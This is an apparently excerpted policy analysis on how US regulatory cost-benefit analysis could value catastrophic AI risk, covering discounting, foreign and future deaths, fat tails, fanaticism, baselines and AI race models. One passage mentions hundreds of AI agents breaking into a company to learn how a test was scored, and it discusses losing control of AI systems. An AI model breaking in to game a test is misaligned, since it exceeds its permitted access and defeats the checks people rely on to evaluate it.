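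The 2003 Circular centres the analysis on US citizens and residents and has agencies report effects abroad separately. An agency can therefore give the foreign death toll, but the main total will not include it. OIRA's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, which announced the 2023 Circular, gives practical reasons for counting effects abroad more fully in some cases. Other countries may respond to what the United States does about a shared problem, and harm abroad can affect US military bases and diplomacy. It also notes that agencies had long counted costs to foreigners who own shares in regulated companies. The main total for a rule on AI developers could therefore include foreign shareholders' lost dividends but exclude their deaths.

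The argument against counting everyone equally is that Americans pay for the rule and elect the government that writes it. Agencies could otherwise justify very large costs at home for benefits that went almost entirely to other countries. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. By their conservative method, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans. That is less than the cost of a $1 trillion programme, but several countries together could easily justify it.

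Counting foreign deaths also requires putting a dollar value on them. People in poorer countries can pay less for safety, so a VSL based on what they would pay is lower. This was one reason Posner did not multiply $7 million by the world's population, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World As We Know It?* Many people would find it offensive for a US agency to value a Kenyan's life at a fraction of an American's. Using the American figure for everyone avoids the offence, but the VSL would then no longer reflect what people in poorer countries would pay.

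For extinction-level risks, counting deaths abroad can change whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test, even if they are valued far below American deaths. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. It averts 33 expected American deaths a year, worth $469 million, so it fails if only those are counted. It also averts about 790 expected deaths abroad. Valuing those at a fifth of the US figure brings the total benefit to about $2.7 billion, and the rule passes.

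### People not yet born

An analysis of catastrophe involves both future people who will be born whatever happens, whom a disaster would leave poorer or sicker, and those who will be born only if humanity survives. Agencies have long experience with the first group, such as in regulating nuclear waste. Winter and colleagues proposed listing future generations as a group when an agency reports who gains and loses from a rule. This would work well for people who inherit a damaged world, but it is much harder to say what someone loses by never existing.

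The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, explains the disagreement in the philosopher Derek Parfit's terms. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of wellbeing in it, so extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no value, and points to how often people speak of being good ancestors.

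Benefit-cost analysis cannot settle how to value future people, because nobody can observe what unborn people would pay to exist. Counted at full value, their lives would also outweigh everything else in the analysis. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives and each counts at $14.2 million, a rule that cut the chance of extinction by one in ten billion would be worth $1.4 billion before discounting.

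Shulman and Thornley think this is a good reason to leave such lives out of government policy. A government that gave them full weight might have to cut Social Security and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. They want governments to fund measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, plus anything else living people are willing to pay for on behalf of the future. That amount could be large if people care about their descendants, but an agency would need evidence of it, such as a survey. Posner's doubling and Jones's single future generation are both guesses at how much the future should count.

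Whether to count unborn people matters less when a disaster could come soon. Most of the people Shulman and Thornley's package would save are already alive, and saving them is enough for it to pass a cost-benefit test. Counting unborn people changes the result mainly for measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild.

### Discounting a distant catastrophe

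At the rates agencies have used, $1 of harm has the following value today:

| Harm occurs in | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 55 cents | 41 cents | 13 cents |
| 100 years | 14 cents | 5 cents | 0.1 cents |

Suppose a rule costs $300 million now and averts $1 billion of expected harm 30 years from now. It passes a cost-benefit test at discount rates of 2% and 3% but fails at 7%. If the harm is 100 years away, the rule fails at all three rates.

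These results seem reasonable for money but are harder to accept for lives. Leigh points out that at a 5% annual discount rate, one person's life today is worth more than 8 billion lives five centuries from now. Defenders of discounting answer that they are comparing uses of money, since a dollar not spent on safety today can grow and pay for more safety later. The VSL also tends to rise with incomes, which offsets part of the discount. If it grows by 1% a year after inflation, then at a 3% discount rate, preventing a death in 30 years is worth about 55% as much as preventing one today, which is close to the result at a 2% rate with no growth.

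Uncertainty about future interest rates is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future. If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a dollar of harm in 100 years is worth either 37 cents or 0.1 cents today. The average is about 18 cents, which is what a constant rate of 1.7% would give. Averaging the two rates instead gives 4%, which makes the dollar worth 2 cents. For this reason, the 2023 Circular set lower rates for more distant years, but agencies could no longer use them once the 2003 version was back in force.

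The zero discount rate that Winter and colleagues suggested for irreversible harm has a precedent. In 1968 the economist William Baumol argued for reserving low rates for irreversible losses. Winter and colleagues present the zero rate as a narrow exception, but it could apply widely, because they would use it for any regulation that changes the probability of irreversible harm, and many ordinary rules slightly affect the chance of extinction.

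Economists usually object, as Sunstein and Rowell do, that a zero discount rate on future lives rewards delay. If an agency invests $100 million at 3% for 30 years, it will have about $243 million. If saving a life still costs the same, the agency can then save 2.4 times as many lives as it could today, and a zero rate counts those lives in full. By this reasoning the agency should wait, and it would have the same reason to wait again after 30 years.

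This objection is a good one for a slow and steady danger. It is weaker for AI, because an agency that waits 30 years cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens in ten. The second part of the objection, that money spent on safety leaves later generations poorer, applies to AI as much as to anything else. At 3%, $1 billion invested for a century becomes about $19 billion. If an agency instead spends the $1 billion on a rule that does not work, the later generations it meant to help lose that $19 billion.

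### What changes if the danger is near

The three choices interact. Suppose an AI rule costs $4 billion now and cuts the chance of human extinction at some later date by 1 in 500,000. The next table gives the present value of the rule's benefits for different dates, using a VSL of $14.2 million for Americans and a fifth of that for everyone else.

| Whose deaths count, and the discount rate | Danger in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
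|---|---|---|---|
| Living Americans, 2% | $7.7 billion | $5.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Living Americans, 3% | $7.0 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Living Americans, 7% | $4.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Americans, doubled for future people, 3% | $13.9 billion | $7.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Everyone now living, 3% | $40.2 billion | $22.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Everyone now living, 7% | $27.5 billion | $7.1 billion | $0.1 billion |

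If the danger is ten years away, the rule passes in every row, so the agency doesn't need to settle the ethical disputes. At 100 years it fails in every row, although counting everyone at a 2% discount rate would bring the benefit to about $7.5 billion, enough to pass. The discount rate and the choice of whose deaths to count matter most at 30 years. If the agency counts only living Americans, the rule passes at 2%, narrowly fails at 3% and fails badly at 7%. If it also counts foreign deaths, the rule passes even at 7%.

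Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a few decades, so whether to count foreign deaths will often matter more than the discount rate. In the table, counting them multiplies the benefit almost sixfold at any date, while lowering the discount rate from 7% to 3% raises it by less than half when the danger is ten years away. The rule passes easily when the danger is near, but that result depends on the assumed cut in risk. If the rule cut the chance of extinction by 1 in a million instead, it would fail at 2%, 3% and 7% with the danger ten years away, unless the agency counted foreigners or people not yet born.

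## Extreme outcomes and very small probabilities

When an agency multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm, it can run into two problems that people often confuse. The first is fat tails, where extreme outcomes remain likely enough that the expected loss grows without limit as the analyst includes worse and worse ones. The second is fanaticism, where the expected loss is finite but a remote chance of disaster still outweighs everything else the government could do.

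### Bell curves and fat tails

Men's heights roughly follow a bell curve. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, 95% are between 5 feet 3 and 6 feet 3, and the tallest person on record was 8 feet 11. An architect choosing the height of a door doesn't need to plan for someone 12 feet tall.

Share prices are different. Phillips-Robins compares monthly changes in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with a bell curve that has the same average and spread:

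| Largest monthly change, 1871–2021 | On a bell curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | About 16% | 50.3% |
| Fall | About 15% | 26.4% |

Price changes have fat tails, meaning that extreme changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Some have been so large that, under a bell curve, they would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. Wars, earthquakes and pandemics also have fat tails, and a few of the worst pandemics account for most pandemic deaths.

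An agency can badly underestimate a catastrophic risk from AI by leaving out the worst cases. Suppose AI-assisted biological attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Attacks that kill between 100 million and 1 billion people then contribute as many expected deaths as attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000. If the agency ignores attacks that kill more than 10 million, it misses almost half of the expected deaths.

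Computer simulations can miss the worst cases too. An agency that runs 10,000 simulations has about a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster at least once. If the disaster does appear, the simulations will overestimate its probability by a factor of at least 100. The agency would do better to calculate the contribution of very rare disasters separately.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that fat tails can make an expected loss infinite. He was writing about climate change, where scientists were unsure how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Phillips-Robins gives an example in which warming has a 5% chance of exceeding five degrees. Under a bell curve, warming above about six degrees would then be very unlikely, but with a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1%.

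Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached what he called the "dismal theorem" in four steps:

1. People are risk averse, so an extra dollar is worth more to them when they are poor. In his formula, its value is proportional to *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is consumption and *η* measures risk aversion. If *η* is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.
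2. The growth of consumption (the change in its logarithm) follows a bell curve, but nobody knows the curve's variance, which measures how spread out it is.
3. People estimate the variance from a limited number of observations, which can never completely rule out a much larger one. Averaging over the possible variances turns the bell curve into a distribution with fat tails, called Student's t.
4. As disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite.

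To illustrate the fourth step, let *y* be the fall in the logarithm of consumption, and suppose its probability density shrinks in proportion to 1/*y*^10. With *η* at 2, the value of an extra dollar grows as *e*^(2*y*). Multiplying 1/*y*^10 by *e*^(2*y*) gives about 0.05 when *y* is 10 and about 23,000 when *y* is 20, and the product keeps growing as *y* increases.

Taken literally, Weitzman's theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has to remove the possibility of catastrophe. More data would not change this, because the result holds for any finite number of observations. Weitzman concluded that the more uncertain the probability of an extreme disaster, the more seriously a risk-averse society should take it.

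### Where to put the floor

The obvious reply is that losses cannot be infinite. A *y* of 20 means consumption has fallen by a factor of 485 million, and everyone would starve long before it fell that far. Phillips-Robins treats human extinction as the worst possible outcome and points out that people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things, so they do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad.

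Weitzman agreed that the model needs a floor. He set one using a number, *λ*, that works like the value of a statistical life (VSL) but covers the survival of civilisation. An ordinary VSL is roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption, and he thought the figure for civilisation could be much higher. If *η* is 2 and the chance of catastrophe is *q*, his equations imply that society would pay this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

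Share = *qλ* / (1 + *qλ*)

| Chance of catastrophe | *λ* = 100 | *λ* = 1,000 | *λ* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Weitzman gave the 83% figure as an example. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer depends on where the analyst sets the floor. For a 0.01% risk, changing *λ* from 100 to 10,000 raises the payment from 1% of consumption to 50%, and no experiment or market price can show which value is right. Phillips-Robins concludes that agencies should treat such results as suggesting a direction for policy rather than as definitive answers.

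As with ordinary safety programmes, an analyst cannot add up these payments across dangers. With *λ* at 100, society would pay 33% of its consumption to remove one 0.5% risk, but only about 75% to remove six such risks. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) points out that choosing which of several catastrophes to avert is not straightforward.

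### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, questioned the theorem's assumptions. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, he argued, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. He thought real societies would accept a tiny risk of ruin if removing it were extremely expensive.

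He also showed that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. In his simplified version, an infinite value also requires risk aversion above 1 + *k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. To estimate *k*, he studied falls in output per person, mainly in a sample of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, but his estimates of *k* still ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. Even at his lowest estimate, risk aversion would have to be above about 3.3, and Weitzman had used 2.

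This is good evidence about economic slumps but weak evidence about AI. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst falls, and the survivors could trade with the rest of the world or get aid from it. After a global catastrophe, there would be nobody outside to help. Weitzman also argued that we can't determine how bad the worst case might be from any historical record, however long.

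Nordhaus's most useful objection for an agency is that the theorem does not include the effects of policies. Asteroids too large to deflect add to the expected loss, but they should not affect how much a government spends on deflection. Similarly, an agency should credit an AI testing rule only for the disasters it makes less likely.

He suggests a check, using building codes as an example. An official first plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then the worst in 1,000 years, then 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing, the official can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on the most extreme cases. An agency could do the same for an AI rule by including disasters that kill 1 million people, then 100 million, then everyone.

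Weitzman later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011). That seems the right way to treat the theorem, which gives an agency a reason to examine the worst cases but doesn't establish how much to spend on them.

### Does AI risk have a fat tail?

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other dangers that might fit his theorem. He thought climate change was more worrying than any of them, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He compared the dangers by how much past experience and scientific theory limit the worst case. AI has no failure record, so by this test it looks more like climate change than like asteroids.

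Extinction through loss of control of AI is closer to a single event that either happens or does not than to a range of losses with a fat tail. The loss has a maximum, so the expected loss is the probability multiplied by that maximum. Being unsure of the probability does not make the expected loss infinite. If an agency thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the expected loss is the same as for a probability of 5.05%. Weitzman's 83% example also concerns a single event with a known probability, so the high figure comes from the value he puts on civilisation, not from a fat tail.

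The theorem is more relevant to AI disasters that can be any size, such as cyberattacks or engineered epidemics, than to extinction. For disasters of varying size, an agency needs to know how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows, whereas for extinction it needs to know the probability itself and how much its rule would change that probability.

### When a remote chance outweighs everything else

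Phillips-Robins describes an official choosing between an air-pollution programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives and research with a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the research ranks higher however small the chance. Philosophers call this result fanaticism.

Its best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises Pascal an astronomical reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) gives the mugger a more respectable argument, based on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

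#### The particle accelerator

Richard Posner, the judge who put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, applied this reasoning to particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of quarks that could grow until it consumed the Earth.

In 1999 the laboratory asked a panel of physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they found that established physical laws "firmly excluded" such a disaster. The Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic ray impacts was further evidence against one. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), three physicists associated with the European laboratory CERN reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

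The Brookhaven panel did not say how small a risk would be acceptable, or weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that even an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk allows for 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. At today's VSL, preventing those deaths would be worth $1.7 billion, which might be enough to stop the project.

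An upper limit is the highest risk that a particular piece of evidence cannot rule out. It is not an estimate of the true risk, which may be zero. An agency that used upper limits as estimates could block almost any new kind of experiment.

The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that the strangelet risk was too close to zero for risk-benefit analysis to help. But whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how much harm an accident would do. A one-in-a-billion chance of an accident is negligible if it would hurt ten people, but amounts to six expected deaths if it would kill 6 billion.

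#### The price of ignoring small chances

Rejecting fanaticism also has a cost, which Phillips-Robins explains with a series of choices:

- Option A is certain to save one life.
- Option B has a 0.99999 chance of saving 1,000,000 lives.
- Option C has a 0.99999² chance, or about 99.998%, of saving 1,000,000^10 lives, which is a 1 followed by 60 zeros.

B seems clearly better than A, and C better than B. Each further step lowers the chance of success by a thousandth of one per cent of its previous value and greatly increases the number of lives saved. After about 1.4 million steps, the chance of success is below one in a million. Anyone who prefers A to the final option must either say which step made things worse or accept that every step was an improvement but the final result was not.

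One solution is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, but there is little agreement about where to put it. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, cites proposals ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion. A cut-off would also let an agency change the result by splitting a rule into parts. If the agency ignores anything below one in a million, it would count a rule that cuts the risk by two in a million. But if it split that rule into four equal parts, it would ignore all of them, because each cuts the risk by only half in a million.

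Regulators can limit the problem more simply by counting only living Americans, which caps the benefit of any rule at about $4.7 quadrillion at the current VSL. The series of choices depends on payoffs far larger than the number of people alive. Under the cap, a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk of extinction is worth $4,700, which would not justify a rule.

Counting future people raises that limit enormously. Thorstad quotes a blogger who assumes a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. Cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10^20 would then save 10^28 expected lives, more than a billion billion times the number of people alive today.

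### Why extravagant claims should count for less

A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most restaurants are not perfect, and three reviews are too few to show that this one is. The charity evaluator GiveWell uses this example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to argue that people should adjust rough estimates toward their prior, meaning what they already had reason to expect.

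Suppose an agency's prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation *s*. Someone then claims that a rule has a net benefit of *X*, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of *e*. Bayes' rule gives the adjusted benefit:

Adjusted benefit = *X* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

GiveWell considers the case in which the error *e* is as large as the claim *X*. The table shows the results when *s* is $10 billion, both for this case and for an error that stays at $10 billion.

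| Claimed benefit | Adjusted, if the error equals the claim | Adjusted, if the error stays at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | About $1 billion | $50 billion |
| $1,000 billion | About $0.1 billion | $500 billion |

In the middle column, larger claims are worth less, so Pascal's mugger gains nothing by promising more. This is a much larger correction than allowing for a high chance that the claim is wrong. If an official assumes a 99.99% chance that a claim is worthless, its expected value still rises with every increase in the amount claimed, so the mugger can still win by promising more.

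The last column shows how much the result depends on assuming that the error grows with the size of the claim. Some tiny probabilities can be estimated without large errors. Astronomers, for example, have good evidence for their estimate of the chance of a large asteroid strike, so an agency should not dismiss that estimate as it would a mugger's promise.

The prior may also be wrong. With a standard deviation of $10 billion, a bell curve makes a benefit of $100 billion about 5 billion trillion times less likely than a benefit of zero. Using this prior, the agency would almost rule out a very valuable rule before looking at any evidence. This is an odd assumption for catastrophes, because bell curves are a poor guide to extreme events. In a comment on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that rough estimates need adjusting, but said neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version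 was the right prior for Pascal's mugging.

An agency could also count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe may have started with 10% and lowered it because the arguments were speculative. If the agency lowers the estimate again for the same reason, its figure will be too low.

Weitzman's and GiveWell's conclusions can both apply to an AI rule, although they seem contradictory, because they concern different uncertainties. Weitzman was uncertain about how bad the world might become, and he thought vaguer probabilities made a catastrophe more important. GiveWell thinks vaguer estimates of how much good an action would do deserve less weight. An agency that knows little about AI may therefore have reason to fear it more, but its ignorance is not evidence that a particular rule would help.

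### Is concern about AI fanatical?

Most estimates of AI risk are far higher than those for strangelets. Many experts put the risk at several per cent, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above any cut-off that Thorstad mentions. The Brookhaven physicists could use established physical laws and billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions to show that their machine was safe, but nobody has comparable evidence about advanced AI.

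Thorstad objects to assigning a substantial probability to a dramatic claim without a substantial argument for it. He thinks a 1% chance needs evidence just as much as a 90% chance does. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. Thorstad imagines one in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would give it a probability below 1 in 10^100.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He finds the carols far less credible than the claim he and Thorstad were debating, that humanity faces high risks now but will be much safer later. That claim matters mainly for the value of the very distant future, so an agency that counts only living people can leave it aside. The agency still needs an argument for its estimate of AI risk. A survey of researchers'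 beliefs is some evidence, but it does not include their reasons.

The probability of a catastrophe also differs from the probability that a rule will prevent one. If the risk is 5% and a rule removes a thousandth of that risk, the rule has a 1-in-20,000 chance of preventing the disaster. Acting on such a small chance need not be fanatical. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI.

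Unlike helmets, however, AI rules have no record of preventing injuries. A rule might even increase the risk, for example by moving development to a less careful country. Suppose a rule has a 2-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a 1.9-in-a-million chance of causing it. Counting only living Americans, the first effect is worth about $9.4 billion, but the net benefit is only $470 million. A slightly higher estimate of the chance of causing extinction would turn that benefit into a loss.

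An analysis of a particular AI rule can therefore be fanatical even though concern about AI is not fanatical in itself. This is most likely when the agency has little evidence that the rule would work and relies on the size of the catastrophe to justify it.

### A written case beside the numbers

This is why the Phillips-Robins amendment calls for a written justification as well as a calculation. The justification is meant to make officials think through their decision and consult outside experts, and to give Congress and the public reasoning they can challenge.

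Requiring an agency to explain how its rule would reduce the risk can be a safeguard. Suppose an agency claims that labelling AI-generated images would cut the annual chance of extinction by one in a billion, which is worth $4.7 million a year in American lives. The figure looks modest, and nobody can disprove it. But the agency would struggle to explain how a label on a picture could stop an AI system from killing everyone. A rule on isolating AI agents would be easier to explain, because the agency could start from the barriers that failed in the Hugging Face attack.

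The written case could also become a loophole. An agency can use a vivid story to defend a rule that the quantitative estimates don't justify, and reviewers who dislike a well-supported rule can dismiss its story as implausible. GiveWell prefers an openly stated intuition to a very rough formula, but admits that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want. Outsiders can at least check a formula for consistency.

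Intuition may be especially unreliable about AI. Farber warns that officials find it hard to judge situations far outside their experience, and losing control of an AI system would be such a situation. In 1990, most people would probably have found it implausible that hundreds of AI agents would break into a company to learn how a test was scored.

The requirement would work best if the written case had to explain the calculation and could not override it. An official who thinks a rule's estimated benefit is too high or too low should have to say whether the error is in the probability, the size of the harm or the effect of the rule, and then show the result with a more reasonable figure. The amendment already requires agencies to write such a case for rules that might make a catastrophe more likely, too. Without that provision, only safety rules would need a convincing written case in addition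 to good numbers.

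## What would happen without the rule, and what the rule would cost

An agency can credit a rule only with what the rule changes. If developers would have isolated their AI agents anyway, a rule requiring isolation prevents nothing, however dangerous the agents are. For AI, the agency's baseline forecast may be out of date before the agency finishes writing the rule.

### A baseline that keeps moving

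The 2003 Circular tells agencies to consider how the market will evolve, what other governments will require and how well companies will comply. An analyst can make reasonable guesses about these factors for portable heaters, but for AI they can change within months.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a leading developer's computing power doubles every six months. At that pace, a rule that took two years to write would apply to developers with 16 times the computing power they had when the agency started.

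Developers also adopt some safeguards without being required to. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

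Suppose an agency wants to require outside audits and expects them to cut the risk from each developer by 20%. If developers responsible for four fifths of the risk already get these audits under a voluntary accord, the rule cuts the total risk by only 4%. The rule also costs less, because those companies would have paid for their audits anyway. But companies can abandon a voluntary accord. If the accord has a 25% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 42% chance of lasting three years, and the rule's expected cut in total risk in the third year rises to about 13%. Most of that cut comes from the possibility that the accord will have collapsed by then.

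State laws also complicate the forecast. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly double the number from the year before, and almost 150 became law. The count is a poor measure of state action on catastrophic risk, because it includes laws on subjects such as deepfakes and biased decisions. The California and New York laws on frontier models matter much more to the forecast, but Congress or the courts could override them.

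The 2003 Circular lets an agency use more than one baseline when the choice makes a large difference. For an AI rule, an agency could show the results with the accord and the state laws in force, and again without them. The public should know if the rule passes a benefit-cost test only in the second case.

### When development moves elsewhere

A rule can make the developers it covers safer and still leave the world no safer, if it pushes their work to other companies or countries. Suppose a rule cuts the risk from each covered project by a fraction *c*, but a fraction *m* of the projects move to developers who are *k* times as dangerous as the covered ones were before the rule. As a share of the original risk, the total falls by:

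Net reduction = *c*(1 − *m*) − *m*(*k* − 1)

The first term is the gain from projects that stay and become safer, and the second is the extra risk from projects that move. The table shows the net reduction in risk for a rule that cuts each remaining project's risk by 30%.

| Share of projects that move | New developers equally dangerous (*k* = 1) | Twice as dangerous (*k* = 2) | Four times as dangerous (*k* = 4) |
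|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 27% | 17% | −3% |
| 25% | 22.5% | −2.5% | −52.5% |

Displacement can cancel most of the rule's benefit, but it makes things worse only if the new developers are more careless than the old ones were before the rule. An opponent who says that development will move to another country has to show how much would move and how careful the developers there are. An agency that ignores displacement is assuming that no development would move (*m* = 0).

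If developers move abroad, the agency still has to count the risk they take with them, because an uncontrolled AI system in another country could kill Americans. The agency can design the rule so that fewer developers leave. A rule that covers every model sold in the United States gives them less reason to move than one that covers only models trained there. Export controls on chips also limit where the largest projects can go.

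Governments can sometimes stop a race to the bottom at home through regulation, but competition between countries is harder to manage because no regulator has authority over them all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two to cooperate on it. Officials might come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

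### How rivals respond

Even if no project moves, a rule can change how fast developers work. Gan models three companies that divide their computing power between improving their models, making them safer and serving customers. Each gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. They go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

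| Policy in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No limit on speed | 75% |
| One company slows down sharply | 57% |
| All three must slow down by the same amount | 6% |
| All three must raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, with no limit on speed | 54% |

When one company slows down, its rivals also slow, from 50% to 35% of their computing power, but this achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. The common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months.

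The last row is closest to an ordinary safety rule. Companies respond to the extra safety by racing faster, raising the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 75%. Gan measures this effect in a related case, where safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction. An agency that assumed an unchanged pace would overstate its rule's benefit by about a third.

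The 75% starting risk is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule cuts the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that the model would produce the assumed pace. An agency should therefore consider how rivals would respond, but not use the model's percentages.

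*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would each prefer to stop a dangerous project if the other stopped too. Fudenberg and Koh mention that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. In the model, if each company learns immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to respond in time.

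A reporting rule could reduce risk without restricting anyone, by letting companies confirm that a rival has slowed down. But when companies only partly trust each other, Fudenberg and Koh find that somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each company then has more reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AI that matches humans across most tasks. Above a critical number of competitors, the companies keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. In some versions of the model, mergers can improve the outcome, contrary to the usual assumption in regulatory analysis that a rule does harm when it drives out small competitors.

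These results come from mathematics, but there is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, a rule that slows only the leaders could make those leaders less careful once rivals pass them. Companies may not behave the same way, because the participants had no engineers, lawyers or regulators to answer to.

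### Which measures experts expect to work

An agency also needs evidence that its chosen measure would change what developers do. Romanosky and colleagues looked for such evidence in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. Romanosky and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

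The experts rated most of the categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the final round they had become more sceptical that most were feasible.

| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Mandatory safety standards |
| | Government restrictions on particular actors |

They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest focusing on measures that do not need the federal government, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers.

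An agency should be careful about using this ranking to choose a rule. The experts judged whether measures were feasible as well as desirable, so a measure could rank low because Congress would never pass it, even though it might work very well if enacted. The panel was small and entirely American, and it answered before the California and New York laws, the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord. Above all, the study collected opinions about the measures and did not observe their effects.

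The ranking also conflicts with the way agencies measure benefits. Voluntary standards ranked high, but the accord suggests that they are the measure developers are most likely to adopt without a rule, which may be because they require little. An agency that endorses a standard companies already follow can claim almost no benefit. Mandatory audits ranked low, yet they would change the behaviour of companies that refuse to volunteer.

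Disclosure incentives avoid some of this difficulty. A company may not test for dangers if it fears that reporting them will lead to a lawsuit. Legal protection could change that, but it would have to be narrow, because a company that could avoid all liability by disclosing a danger would have less reason to fix it.

### Paperwork is cheap and delay may not be

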